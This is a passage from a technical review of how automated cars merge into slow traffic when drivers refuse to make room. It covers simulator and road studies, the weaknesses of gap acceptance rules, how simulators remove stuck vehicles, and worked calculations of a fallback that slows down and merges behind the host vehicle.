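In another virtual-reality study, the merging behaviour that succeeded most often was also the one people found most aggressive. Lee, Britten and colleagues (2023), in *Coming In!*, seated 14 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a city street at 12 m/s, 20 m behind the car in front. Participants could press a button to let in a car requesting entry from the next lane.

| Behaviour of the car asking to enter | Participants who allowed it |
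|---|---|
| Moves 0.75 m sideways, then signals | 100% |
| Signals only | 53.8% |
| Matches its position to the gap, then signals | 46.1% |
| Tilts its body to one side, then signals | 46.1% |
| Drives alongside without asking | 0% |

Some participants said that the sideways movement made them feel angry or unsafe, but all of them let the car in. Fewer than half let it in when it matched the gap and then signalled, which is the behaviour closest to Goto and Eder's program. Several people had not recognised this as a request, so the rest include drivers who did not notice as well as drivers who refused. The sample is very small (the percentages fit 13 answers per behaviour), and pressing a button takes less effort than slowing down. One participant said she would let an automated car in more often than a human driver, because it could not recognise that she did not want to.

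### Limits of the experiment

Twenty-five people are enough to detect fairly large differences between behaviours, but too few to estimate how often drivers in general would refuse to make room. Goto and Eder used a simulator because driving real cars so close together would be dangerous and the scenarios would be hard to repeat exactly. But volunteers in a headset could not feel the braking or be hurt. They also met a merging car 12 times in half an hour, so they would soon have known what to expect.

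The participants had done most of their driving in the United Kingdom, where official advice recommends merging in turn at very low speed, so they may have been more willing to yield than drivers elsewhere. The study also did not separate drivers by temperament, unlike *TGLD* (2025), in which 18 aggressive and 18 defensive drivers faced an automated car that had to merge in a simulator at Tsinghua University.

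The automated car barely responded to the volunteers. Its position, waiting time and braking were fixed in advance, and the host driver's behaviour affected only the gap check and what followed from it. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reviews earlier work and finds that most studies of drivers facing automated cars likewise use simple, pre-programmed ones. Using such a car makes every trial comparable, but researchers cannot learn from it what would happen if the car changed its approach when a driver began to close the gap.

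The largest omission for this question concerns the fallback, which was the same in all 12 scenarios. Goto and Eder used it only to identify a failed merge and did not compare it with slowing down earlier, trying for the next gap or waiting at the end of the lane. They also did not report separately how volunteers rated the car after refusing to make room for it.

*Please let me merge* (Ehrhardt, 2025), a doctoral thesis, comes closer to such a comparison, though at motorway speeds. In one simulator study, 32 drivers in Germany passed an entry where a car on the slip road drove level with them. The car then accelerated and merged ahead, slowed down early and merged behind, or held its speed for three-quarters of the lane before braking sharply and merging behind. Drivers rated slowing down early as the most cooperative behaviour and braking late as the least, although the car merged behind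 them in both cases. Goto and Eder's car also slows only near the end of its lane, so an earlier decision might have improved its ratings.

Ehrhardt repeated the study with 27 drivers in Britain, who also preferred the car that slowed down. But about a third of them braked so hard that the car merged in front of them anyway, so a host driver will not always go first when a merging car drops back to let them pass. All three collisions were with a car that held its speed.

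### Tests on public roads

In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) later tested automated lane changes in real traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They used five car models on sale to the public, in which the driver usually requests the lane change and the system steers, and had enough data on three of them to study safety distances. In some runs, another of the team's cars drove nearby in the target lane as the host vehicle. All three systems made lane changes that caused the driver behind to slow down. In one case, that driver had to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the people in both cars considered the situation unsafe. The team did not try to repeat it. Because the driver behind was part of the experiment, the results show how hard a host driver may have to brake, but not how often a stranger would refuse to make room.

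In March 2026, Cellina, Kriston and colleagues tested another car on the A31 motorway in France to see whether it respected the minimum distance in UN Regulation No. 79 (*Beyond the Proving Ground*, 2026). Of 27 attempted lane changes, the system completed 18 and suppressed nine. Six of the completed changes began with less than the required distance to the car approaching from behind, and in three of those the shortfall was larger than measurement error could explain. The approaching car was using adaptive cruise control, which slowed it automatically as the test car moved across, so this was not a test of human yielding either.

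## Why a gap acceptance rule fails when no one yields

A gap acceptance rule depends on four assumptions: new gaps keep arriving, the driver can wait for one that is long enough, the gap stays open once the driver has accepted it, and the right minimum gap does not depend on who is driving the vehicle behind. All four are reasonable for a driver at a stop line on a side road, but each can be false for a driver whose lane is about to end beside a slow column of traffic.

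The examples below use Goto and Eder's column again, with 4.5 m cars travelling at 4.4 m/s and 10 m between them.

### New gaps keep arriving

The front bumpers in this column are 14.5 m apart, so a driver at a stop line would see a new gap every 3.3 seconds. A merging car that matches the column's speed stays beside the same gap. To reach another, it has to drive faster or slower, and at a difference of 1 m/s, reaching the next gap takes 14.5 seconds.

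A slower car meets more gaps, but when it finds a good one it has to speed up to match the column, and it falls further behind the column while it accelerates. The table shows both effects on a 100 m lane for a car that accelerates at 1 m/s². The figures exclude the distance needed for the lane change itself.

| Speed of merging car | Time on the lane | New gaps that pass | Distance lost while matching speed |
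|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 m/s | 23 s | None | 0 m |
| 3.4 m/s | 29 s | 2 | 0.5 m |
| 2.4 m/s | 42 s | 5 or 6 | 2 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 71 s | About 15 | 4.5 m |

Encountering more gaps helps a merging car only if some of them are long enough. The random-traffic formula for junctions, e^(−qt), assumes that gaps vary widely. In a column where every driver keeps about 10 m, a car that needs 12.9 m will reject every gap. If one gap in ten were long enough, a car that passed two gaps would have a 19 percent chance of finding one it could use. A side-road driver who waited just over a minute for twenty gaps would have an 88 percent chance.

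A longer merging lane gives the car more chances to merge, up to a point. Wang (2006), in *A merging model for motorway traffic*, found in simulations that longer merging lanes might reduce the number of drivers who reach the end without merging, because more of them can take a following gap. Al-Jameel, in *Towards the Simulation of Ramp Weaving Sections*, simulated stretches where vehicles joining and leaving a motorway cross each other's paths. Lengthening a two-lane section from 100 m to 300 m raised the flow from about 2,200 to 3,100 vehicles an hour, but lengthening it further made no significant difference.

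### The driver can wait

Unlike a driver waiting at a stop line, a driver waiting for a gap in a merging lane uses up road as well as time. At 4.4 m/s, a car reaches the end of a 100 m lane in about 23 seconds.

The car could stop at the lane closing point and wait there as long as necessary, but it would then need a larger gap. While it accelerates from rest to 4.4 m/s at 1 m/s², the column gains 9.7 m on it. With 2 m of clearance at each end, a car already moving with the column needs a gap of 8.5 m, and a stopped car needs 18.2 m. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would reduce this to 13.3 m, which is still more than any gap in the column.

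On a fast road, the car has very little time to wait for a gap. At 25 m/s, it covers a 200 m lane in eight seconds. A six-second lane change uses 150 m, so the car must start within the first two seconds. Stopping at 3 m/s² takes 104 m, so after 3.8 seconds the car can no longer stop gently before the lane ends. If it starts the lane change at the two-second limit, it cannot abort and stop comfortably during the last four seconds of the maneuver.

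### An accepted gap stays open

A host vehicle travelling only 0.5 m/s faster than the merging car can close a 2 m lag gap in four seconds, before the six-second lane change ends. By then, a 1.8 m wide merging car moving sideways at a steady speed between the centres of two 3.5 m lanes has about 1.5 m of its width in the target lane.

A larger threshold gives more protection but makes an acceptable gap harder to find. The next table assumes that there is 2 m of clearance in front and that neither vehicle reacts during the six seconds.

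| Lag gap at the start | Whole gap needed | Lag gap after 6 s if the host vehicle is 0.5 m/s faster | If the host vehicle accelerates at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 8.5 m | Contact after 4 s | Contact after 2.8 s |
| 5 m | 11.5 m | 2 m | Contact after 4.5 s |
| 11 m | 17.5 m | 8 m | 2 m |

The car needs 17.5 m to be safe if the host driver accelerates even gently, so the host driver would first have to drop back by 7.5 m. A driver who has dropped back probably won't then speed up. The margin therefore lets the car merge only after the host driver has yielded, which is when the margin is least needed.

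More elaborate planners have the same problem. The system in *Freeway Merging in Congested Traffic based on Multipolicy Decision Making* (2017) could switch between gaps as the traffic changed, and it merged more reliably than a policy that always used the gap human drivers had chosen. It still failed occasionally when the following vehicle accelerated hard to reduce the gap or the leading vehicle braked hard.

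*A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios* (2019) added a fail-safe manoeuvre for such cases. The planner used it in about 10 percent of simulated merges. Typically, the car was already too close to the give-way line to stop smoothly when the vehicle behind the gap accelerated and the planner predicted that the gap would close. None of the simulated merges ended in a collision. With less defensive settings, the car merged into the gap more often but also used the fail-safe more often.

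### The threshold does not depend on the other driver

Suppose two host drivers both start 10 m behind their leading vehicles, and one brakes at 0.5 m/s² to yield while the other speeds up at the same rate. A threshold of 12.9 m rejects both gaps at the start, although the yielding driver's gap reaches 12.9 m after 3.4 seconds. A threshold of 8.5 m accepts both, although the accelerating driver's gap soon shrinks below 8.5 m. No threshold based only on the gap at the start can distinguish these two drivers. Repeating the check allows the yielding driver's gap to be accepted once it is large enough, but a driver may still be about to close a gap that passes the check.

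*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) scores a gap by multiplying three influences on the chance of merging: the gap's size, the distance to it, and the other driver's willingness to yield. The software updates its estimate of that willingness as it observes how the driver responds. If two gaps are equally large and near, but one driver's willingness makes success three times as likely, that driver's gap scores three times as high. A gap acceptance rule would rate the two gaps the same. Multiplying the three influences assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful, since a driver who does not want to let anyone in may also follow more closely.

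Each side may also be waiting for the other. The merging car will not move across until the gap has grown, and the host driver may not widen the gap until the car appears to be merging. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) notes that when the gaps are too small, the car can merge only if vehicles in the main lane "agree to yield". Using the indicator may be enough to get them to yield, but the gap check itself does not prompt them to.

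### Failures of safety and failures of progress

A merging car that follows a gap rule can fail in four ways when no one yields.

| Failure | How it happens | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| No merge at all | No gap within reach meets the threshold. If the lane continues to an exit, the car misses its route | Progress |
| Stop at the lane closing point | The lane ends while the car is still waiting, and the car now needs a larger gap | Progress, with some danger from traffic behind |
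| Forced merge | The software lowers or drops the threshold, and the host driver has to brake | Safety |
| Gap closes during the merge | The host vehicle speeds up, or the leading vehicle slows down, after the check | Safety |

Safety and progress need separate measurements because a car can score perfectly on one by giving up the other. A car that never leaves its lane will never cut anyone off, so counting only collisions would make it look like the best at merging. A car that forces its way in would be favoured if only completed merges counted.

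Tang and Hu's merging model shows how a strict rule can lead to a forced merge. Each vehicle on the entry ramp must merge exactly once, and if it reaches the end of the lane without finding a satisfactory gap, it changes lanes regardless of the headway. With the parameters used earlier, only 2.7 percent of random headways are long enough at 1,800 vehicles an hour, so a vehicle with ten gaps in reach would have a 76 percent chance of finding none acceptable. It would then merge at the end of the lane into whatever gap was beside it, even though the rule had required a lag gap of 103 m at 25 m/s.

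Raising the threshold makes ordinary merges safer, but more vehicles then reach the end of the lane and merge without any check, so the threshold is a poor guide to how safe the vehicle is.

### How traffic simulators met the problem

Developers of traffic simulators ran into these failures long before automated cars did. A simulator has to move every vehicle by rules, and *State-of-the-art of micro-simulation models* (Gibson, 2012) lists a gap acceptance model as one of its three main components, along with models of car-following and lane changing. A simulated driver that finds no gap can't improvise as a human would, because it has only the rules in the program.

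In *Lane Changing And Merging Under Congested Conditions In Traffic Simulation Models*, Hidas (2005) compared four simulators: AIMSUN, ARTEMiS, PARAMICS and VISSIM. He ran each one on hypothetical road layouts where many vehicles had to merge or change lanes, and increased the traffic step by step. An earlier conference paper on AIMSUN, ARTEMiS and VISSIM, *Evaluation lane changing and merging microsimulation models*, found their overall results realistic and reasonably close to one another. But all three programs produced "lost vehicles". The paper treats these as failures of the models' procedures and advises caution with results for heavy congestion.

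According to Al-Jameel, a lost vehicle in the AIMSUN simulator was one that had not found a suitable gap after a maximum time, and the program let it continue in the wrong direction. In another simulator, INTEGRATION, vehicles instead stopped where the roads divide and formed long queues that do not occur in reality. These behaviors correspond to the first two failures in the table above, a missed route and a stop at the end of the lane.

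The overall results could look realistic because most vehicles found a gap, and losing the few that did not hardly changes the average speed on a motorway. But those few are the ones that matter for judging whether a rule can leave a car stranded.

Hidas found in his simulator that only forced and cooperative lane changes gave realistic traffic flow in congestion. Lee's test of a conventional gap rule produced very long merging times, which is consistent with this finding.

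Later simulators have kept the gap check and added other rules. *Merging and diverging operations*, a comparison of SymuVia, Aimsun and SUMO, found that most models of mandatory lane changes are still based on gap acceptance. In Aimsun, a fixed proportion of drivers make room at entries, and drivers who have waited too long accept a smaller safety margin. SUMO can slow the vehicle behind the gap to make room. But with default settings, the three programs reproduced the expected congestion only partly or not at all.

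A simulator can also reproduce accepted gaps without simulating merging realistically. *Critical Assessment of Microscopic Simulation Models for Simulating Turbulence around Motorway Ramps* tested the simulators VISSIM and MOTUS against detailed recordings from the Netherlands. The simulated distributions of accepted gaps were similar in shape to the real ones, but the simulators did not realistically reproduce where vehicles changed lanes or how headways were distributed. Comparing accepted gaps is also a limited test because it leaves out vehicles that never merge.

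### Removing stuck vehicles

Some simulators remove vehicles that cannot merge. In VISSIM, such a vehicle stops a set distance before the point by which it must change lanes. PTV Group's manual, *Editing the driving behavior parameter Lane change behavior*, calls the maximum wait there the "diffusion time", after which the program removes the vehicle and writes a warning to an error file.

SUMO is an open-source simulator from the German Aerospace Center. According to its documentation, if a vehicle at the front of a queue before an intersection moves at less than 0.1 m/s for 300 seconds, the default limit, SUMO "teleports" it to the next free stretch of road on its route. If there is no room there, the vehicle continues along its route outside the network, invisible to other vehicles, until SUMO finds a space for it or it reaches the end of its route.

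The program gives a reason for each of these teleports. "Yield" means the vehicle was on a low-priority road and found no gap in the traffic with priority, and "wrong lane" means its lane did not lead where it needed to go. Users can set a shorter limit for vehicles stuck in the wrong lane of a fast road. A vehicle that creeps at more than 0.1 m/s resets the count, so one that keeps edging towards the end of its lane may not register as stuck.

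Removal can be common in heavy traffic. Lara, a SUMO user, reported 1,155 teleports in a simulated rush hour with 50,000 vehicles and people. Of the teleports, 452 were for "yield", 182 were for "wrong lane", and the rest were for traffic jams. In another exchange on the same mailing list, *Teleporting Vehicle* (Romano, 2021), a developer said that, as a rule of thumb, the team tolerated teleports in large simulations if they were below 0.1 percent of total traffic. That would be fewer than 50 teleports for 50,000 vehicles.

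Removing stuck vehicles keeps them from blocking a whole simulated network, but it can also hide the failure of the gap rule. Suppose 95 out of 100 merging vehicles find a gap after 5 seconds, and the other five would each wait 300 seconds. The average wait would be almost 20 seconds. If the program removes vehicles after 30 seconds and the analyst averages only those that merged, the result is 5 seconds. The queue behind each stuck vehicle also clears after 30 seconds instead of 300, and traffic beyond the merge is lighter because five vehicles are missing.

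Maryland's road agency, MDOT SHA, warns about this in its *VISSIM Modeling Guidance* (2016). Some analysts set the waiting time before removal to 30 seconds or less, reasoning that real drivers do not stop for long to merge. The agency agrees that such stops are unrealistic, but it tells analysts to correct the driving behaviour or road layout that causes them. If its reviewers see frequent removals after an analyst has shortened the time, they will probably reject the model because it does not show how queues form and disperse. The agency allows a shorter time if the analyst can document that traffic volumes, queues and travel times still match the calibration.

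The same problem could affect simulated tests of an automated car. If the car stops at the end of its lane and the program removes it, it has caused no collision, and its wait may be missing from the average. The removal may still be traceable, because VISSIM logs a warning and one of SUMO's output files counts teleports. However, another SUMO file, which records vehicles' movements, omits them while they are teleporting. A test should therefore count every removal of a merging car as a failed merge.

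### The frozen robot problem

Robots moving through crowds have a more general version of this problem. Trautman and Krause (2010) called it the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman (2013) describes this as a fundamental obstacle for classical motion planning in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*.

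Trautman and Krause concluded that a robot needs more than better predictions of where people will walk. In the longer version of their abstract posted by fish60 (2010), in *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010*, they wrote that individual predictions and their uncertainty "have little to do with" the problem. If the software of a robot 60 cm wide assumes that nobody will step aside, the robot has no way through a row of people standing 50 cm apart, even if it knows everyone's position exactly. In reality, someone would probably move once the robot came close.

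Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates people's cooperation. They developed a prediction method in which the robot and people affect each other's movements.

The merging car is in a similar position. If it needs a 12.9 m gap and every gap is 10 m, it has no way in, even if it measures each one to the nearest centimetre. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* makes the link explicitly, noting that planners have to consider interaction to avoid such deadlocks. Unlike a robot, which can often freeze where it is, the car keeps moving and using up its lane after the software has run out of acceptable options.

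The comparison also shows that anticipating cooperation helps only if the host driver would make room once the car showed that it intended to merge. In that case, the gap rule misses an opportunity. If the host driver would not make room under any circumstances, the rule is right to keep the car out, and a planner that expected the driver to yield would be wrong and possibly dangerous. "No one yields" can describe either situation, and the size of the gap does not show which one the car is in.

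### The case for keeping the rule

The best defence of the rule is that it works well for its intended purpose. It never relies on the main-road driver's goodwill, so it suits a junction, where that driver has priority and the driver on the side road can wait. It also fits the law at most motorway entries.

In practice, a merging car may seldom have to find a gap without another driver yielding. Al-Jameel studied seven British weaving sections and found that drivers made room by courtesy more than 90 percent of the time. If exactly 90 percent of host drivers yielded, independently of one another, only 1 percent of merging cars would meet two refusals in a row. On a ramp with 600 merging cars an hour, that would still be six cars an hour, so developers cannot ignore them. The 90 percent finding also comes from human drivers yielding to one another, and people might not yield as readily to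 an automated car.

Another advantage is that engineers can check the rule. *Modeling Vehicle Movement*, the current manual for the Aimsun simulator, gives a rule that accepts a gap if the distances and calculated speeds remain positive and no vehicle has to brake harder than a set limit. Anyone with a recording of the vehicles' positions and speeds can repeat the calculation and see whether the software should have allowed the merge. A prediction that a driver was 70 percent likely to yield is much harder to check, because a single refusal does not prove it wrong.

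Developers can also make the threshold depend on urgency. In VISSIM, drivers are willing to brake harder, or make the vehicle behind brake harder, as they get closer to the point where they must stop. For example, an analyst could set a limit of 3 m/s² at that point and reduce it by 1 m/s² for every 50 m before it, down to 1 m/s². A driver 50 m away would then accept a gap that made the vehicle behind brake at 2 m/s², but a driver 100 m away would not. This is closer to how people merge, and it removes one weakness of a fixed threshold, because the car can reject poor gaps early and still accept them later.

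However, an urgency term cannot lengthen the gap. By default, VISSIM requires at least 0.5 m of clearance at each end, so a 4.5 m car needs a gap of at least 5.5 m regardless of urgency. If the host driver closes the gap to 5 m, the car cannot enter.

At the end of the lane, where merging is most urgent, Lee's formula gives a critical lag gap of only 1.5 m. A host vehicle travelling 0.5 m/s faster than the merging car would close that gap in three seconds, halfway through the lane change. Lowering the threshold lets more cars into the target lane, but only by making them rely more on the host driver to brake.

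Simulators provide that braking themselves. VISSIM's vehicles slow down to let another vehicle in if this requires braking at no more than 3 m/s². In Aimsun, the analyst sets the percentage of vehicles that cooperate, and a merging vehicle can select a gap that is still too small if the vehicle behind the gap is cooperative. This information is available in the simulation because the program assigns the role. An automated car on a real road will not have it, so an urgency rule that works in simulation may do so partly because of this information.

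## The fallback: slowing down and merging behind the host vehicle

If the host driver does not make room, the merging vehicle can slow down and merge behind the host vehicle instead. Goto and Eder's car did this near the lane closing point whenever a volunteer refused to make room. The fallback does not require the host driver to cooperate, but it uses more of the merging lane and needs a large enough gap behind the host vehicle.

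### The procedure

| Step | What the software must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the refusal | Whether the host vehicle is dropping back from the leading vehicle | It mistakes a driver who is slow to react for one who refuses |
| Cancel the merge | Whether any part of the merging vehicle is over the lane marking | The vehicle brakes after it has entered the target lane |
| Brake within the merging lane | The distance to the lane closing point and to the vehicle behind | The vehicle brakes too late and has to stop, or too hard for the driver behind |
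| Let the host vehicle pass | The host vehicle's speed and length | The host driver slows down too, and the vehicles stay side by side |
| Check the next gap | How large the gap will be once the merging vehicle is back up to speed | The gap passes the check but is too small by the time the vehicle is ready |
| Match speed | The speed of the column and the merging vehicle's own acceleration | The vehicle falls back further while it accelerates |
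| Enter | Whether the gap is still open | The next driver closes up, or a vehicle from behind in the merging lane takes the gap |

A time limit is one simple way to detect a refusal. *Algorithmic Approaches to Enhance Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a lane-change controller that waits for a safe gap, with a timeout on the wait. But with a 10-second limit, a vehicle could travel 44 m at 4.4 m/s or 250 m at 25 m/s before timing out, so at a merge it is better to base the limit on the length of lane remaining.

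Cancelling the merge is safest while the vehicle is still entirely in its own lane. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes tests in which a car running Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, met another vehicle merging at a roundabout. In two test cases, the automated car went first but then braked instead of accelerating. The other vehicle hit it from behind in all six runs, while the automated car was moving at only 0.5 to 1.2 m/s.

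The host driver may also brake in response, as about a third did in Ehrhardt's British study. If both vehicles slow down at the same rate, the merging vehicle uses up its lane without falling back. The software therefore has to keep comparing the two speeds while it brakes.

### A worked case

Suppose the merging car and the host vehicle are both 4.7 m long and travel at 4.4 m/s, and the merging car's rear bumper is level with the host vehicle's front bumper. To end up 2 m behind the host vehicle, the merging car has to fall back by both vehicles' lengths plus 2 m, or 11.4 m.

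If the merging car brakes at a rate b and the host vehicle keeps its speed, the merging car falls back by ½bt² in t seconds. At 0.5 m/s², it falls back 11.4 m in about 6.8 seconds, during which it covers about 18 m of road and slows to 1.0 m/s.

At that moment, the merging car is 2 m behind the host vehicle, which is still pulling away at 3.4 m/s. If the merging car accelerates at 1 m/s², it takes 3.4 seconds to regain its speed and falls another 5.7 m back, ending up 7.7 m behind the host vehicle. With 2 m of clearance at its rear, it needs a gap of 14.4 m, although a check that ignored the acceleration would give 8.7 m. In a column with 10 m gaps, the car would end up alongside the next vehicle.

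The car can avoid this by accelerating sooner. If it brakes for 5.5 seconds and then accelerates, it reaches the speed of the column exactly 2 m behind the host vehicle. But it has to start accelerating while the front 1.8 m of the car is still beside the host vehicle, so the software must predict that the host driver will keep going.

| Manoeuvre | Time | Road used | Lowest speed | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
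| Brake at 0.5 m/s² until 2 m behind, then accelerate | 10.1 s | 27 m | 1.0 m/s | 14.4 m |
| Brake at 0.5 m/s², accelerate sooner | 8.3 s | 25 m | 1.6 m/s | 8.7 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s², accelerate sooner | 5.8 s | 14 m | 0.5 m/s | 8.7 m |

Ordinary car-following software does not produce this manoeuvre by itself. In the Intelligent Driver Model, a vehicle brakes harder as the distance to the vehicle ahead shrinks, and that distance is zero or negative while the two are side by side. An earlier extension of the model therefore made the vehicle brake as hard as possible until the other vehicle was in front.

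In *Gap Approaching Intelligent Driver Model for Interactive Simulation of Merging Scenarios*, Fischer, Bührle and Stiller make the merging car drop back gradually by having it follow an imaginary vehicle. The imaginary vehicle starts at a normal following distance ahead of the merging car and drifts back until it coincides with the host vehicle at a set time. The software can choose that time so that the merging car reaches the gap before the lane ends.

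Fischer and colleagues simulated 2,000 merges at about 15 m/s, in which the vehicle at the front of the gap started about 80 m from the end of the lane. With the imaginary vehicle, the merging car always drew level with the gap in time. A simpler smoothing method, which had no way to set a deadline, failed in about 2 percent of runs. The simulations covered only movement along the road, not the lane change itself. The drivers in the target lane only followed one another, so none tried to shut the car out.

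### The latest starting point

The merging car needs enough road to fall back, regain its speed and change lanes. If it has to fall back by s metres, brakes at b and accelerates at a, the time to do so is:

t = √(2s(1/a + 1/b))

In a column moving at speed v, with a lane change that takes T seconds, the fallback must begin at least this far from the lane closing point:

minimum distance = v(t + T) − s

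For the car above, with gentle braking and a six-second lane change, the minimum is 4.4 × (8.3 + 6) − 11.4, or about 51 m. Braking at 2 m/s² reduces it only to 41 m, because the lane change alone takes 26 m. The formula assumes that the car never stops and that the next gap is open when the car reaches it.

The car would therefore have about 11 seconds after entering a 100 m lane to recognise that the host driver is refusing to yield, and about 34 seconds on a 200 m lane.

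At motorway speeds, the merging lane may be too short for the fallback. At 25 m/s, a one-second following distance is 25 m, so the car has to fall back by 34.4 m. If it brakes at 2 m/s² and accelerates at 1 m/s², it needs about 370 m, including the lane change. If the merging lane is too short for this, the car would have to choose its place in the traffic while still on the ramp. Falling back is easier for a car that has not yet reached the speed of the traffic, because the host vehicle will pass it without the car having to brake.

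### Deciding early or late

A car that starts the fallback early can try more than one driver to see who will leave room. In the worked example, the car must drop back another 14.7 m to reach the next gap, which takes 27 m of road. If it also takes 3 seconds to find out whether each driver will leave room, every further attempt uses about 40 m of road. The table shows how many drivers behind the host vehicle the car can try, and the chance that they all refuse if each decides independently.

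| Lane left when the fallback starts | Drivers it can try | All refuse, if each refuses half of the time | All refuse, if each refuses one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 m | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 100 m | 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 150 m | 3 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 200 m | 4 | 6% | 0.01% |

A car that decides early may give up on a host driver who was about to yield. In a slow column, this delays the car by only 2.6 seconds, the time the column takes to move 11.4 m, so deciding early is usually better. Ehrhardt's drivers also rated slowing down early as the most cooperative behaviour.

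A comparison by Tang and Hu seems to favour waiting. They simulated vehicles entering a motorway at 105 km/h from a ramp with a 56 km/h limit and a 150 m merging lane. The vehicles took the first acceptable gap, merged only at the end of the lane, or used Tang and Hu's own method, which chose the merging point that minimised a combination of delay and crash risk. They ran 1,000 simulations with random gaps.

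| Strategy | Delay (vehicle-seconds) | Crash-risk index |
|---|---|---|
| First acceptable gap | 141 | 6.62 |
| End of the lane | 131 | 5.77 |
| Optimised, equal weights | 120 | 5.35 |

Merging late did better than merging early because the vehicles accelerated along the lane and entered closer to the speed of the traffic. But Tang and Hu's rule requires a longer gap at higher speeds. With their parameters, about 3.4 percent of random headways are long enough for a vehicle at ramp speed, but only 1.4 percent are long enough for one at motorway speed. The optimal merging point balances the benefit of a higher entry speed against the smaller share of usable gaps. Tang and Hu reconstructed the early and late strategies from published descriptions, so the exact differences between the three strategies are uncertain.

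The result does not apply when a host driver in a slow column refuses to let a car in. The merging car already matches the traffic's speed, so it gains nothing by going further along the lane. If it waits too long, it will have to brake or stop, and then enter more slowly than if it had decided earlier.

### Entering from a stop

A car that enters more slowly than the column falls back until it has caught up in speed. If the column moves at v and the car enters at v₀, the extra space it needs is:

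extra gap = (v − v₀)² / (2a)

The extra distance a car needs grows with the square of the speed difference. At an acceleration of 1 m/s², a car that enters 1 m/s too slowly needs an extra 0.5 m, while a car that starts from rest beside the 4.4 m/s column needs an extra 9.7 m. Beside traffic at 25 m/s, a stopped car would need an extra 156 m even if it accelerated at 2 m/s².

The car also needs road ahead of it, since it cannot move sideways without moving forwards. In a six-second lane change from rest, it covers about 17 m, so it should stop at least that far before the point where the lane closes.

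The extra gap also costs the target lane capacity, because it leaves a stretch of empty road in front of the entering car. Tang and Hu derive the share of capacity lost:

share lost = q_r × (v_u − v_M)² / (2αv_u)

Here q_r is the number of vehicles entering per second, v_u is the speed of the target lane, v_M is the speed at which vehicles enter, and α is their acceleration. Apart from q_r, this is the extra gap converted into seconds. In recordings from Interstate 80, vehicles entered at about 24 km/h beside traffic whose normal speed was 48 km/h. The formula predicted a flow of 1,174 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,538 if nobody merged, and the actual count was 1,120.

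Each car that enters the 4.4 m/s column from rest delays the column by 2.2 seconds. If 600 cars an hour entered this way, the column would lose more than a third of its capacity. A driver who refuses to make room may therefore save a few seconds but cause a longer delay for the drivers behind.

### When one driver blocks and the next yields

Once the host vehicle has passed, the next driver in the column becomes the host driver, with the same priority and choice. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) represents this as a series of games, meaning decisions whose results for each driver depend on what the other does. The merging driver can change lanes, wait for the host vehicle to pass, or overtake and use the gap further ahead. The host driver can yield or block. Each combination of choices has a payoff for each driver, based mainly on the distance between the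 vehicles and how fast they are closing.

The drivers replay the game every half second. In the repeated version, they add up the payoffs from earlier rounds, so a small change in speed does not immediately reverse a decision. When the host vehicle passes, the merging driver starts a new game with the driver behind it.

In one simulated case, traffic travels at 90 km/h and the merging car at 65 km/h, 15 m ahead of the host vehicle. The merging driver waits, and the host driver blocks the merge by accelerating past the merging car. Kang and Rakha class this as cooperative because both drivers want the host vehicle to go first. The driver behind the host vehicle slows down, and the merging car enters in front of that driver. The merging car speeds up throughout, since the host vehicle is fast enough to pass it anyway.

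In another case, with traffic at 85 km/h and the merging car at 72 km/h, both drivers initially want to go first. At the third decision, one second after the first, the merging driver gives up and waits for the gap behind. In a third case, the vehicles start only 7.5 m apart. Drivers without memory of earlier rounds switch back and forth between two plans, while drivers with memory keep waiting until the host vehicle has passed. Sticking to a decision also lets the host driver predict what an automated car will do.

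With traffic at 80 km/h and the host vehicle 10 m behind, the model suggests that a conflict is likely if the merging car is between 7 and 10 km/h slower than the traffic, because both drivers then try to go first. If the merging car is at least 10 km/h slower, its driver waits. If it is no more than 7 km/h slower, it merges and the host driver yields. To fall back, the merging car should therefore slow down clearly rather than slightly.

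Near the end of the lane, the modelled driver is more inclined to force a way in. The payoff for changing lanes includes this term:

forced-merging payoff = (max(x_safe − x_left, 0) / x_safe)²

Here x_left is the length of lane remaining and x_safe is the distance the driver needs to keep going safely at the current speed. If x_safe is 100 m, the term rises from 0.25 with 50 m left to 0.81 with 10 m left. This increase matches how people behave at the end of a lane, but a designer may not want an automated car to copy it.

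Kang and Rakha fitted the model to 685 decisions on the US-101 motorway and tested it on another 819. The best repeated version predicted 86.9 percent of these correctly, and the version without memory predicted 88.0 percent. The argument for the repeated version is therefore that it behaved more stably in the simulations.

There are two reasons not to rely on the simulation for a slow column. First, the next driver in the simulation yields because yielding has the higher payoff, not because some drivers are more considerate than others. With the values fitted for the best repeated version of the model, a host driver who is no faster than the merging car practically always does better by yielding, so the model would almost never produce a driver who refuses at 4.4 m/s. Second, the recordings contained too few cases in which the merging driver waited while the host driver yielded, so that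 both vehicles slowed down and neither went. The fitted model never predicted that combination in Kang and Rakha's tests.

### A column in which nobody yields

Real drivers often let a car in after another driver has refused. In the "rude" merges that Wang and colleagues filmed in China, the next driver back slowed down. But the table of repeated attempts relies on drivers' decisions being independent, and they may not be. People in the same queue face the same delay and know the same local customs, and a driver who sees the merging car drop back may expect it to drop back again.

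If every driver closes the gap ahead, falling back only leads to another gap that is too small. Each attempt leaves less of the lane and brings the car closer to having to stop, which increases the gap it needs. The software should therefore keep enough road for a smooth stop. Stopping from 4.4 m/s takes about 19 m when braking at 0.5 m/s², or 5 m at 2 m/s², plus the 17 m needed to change lanes later from rest.

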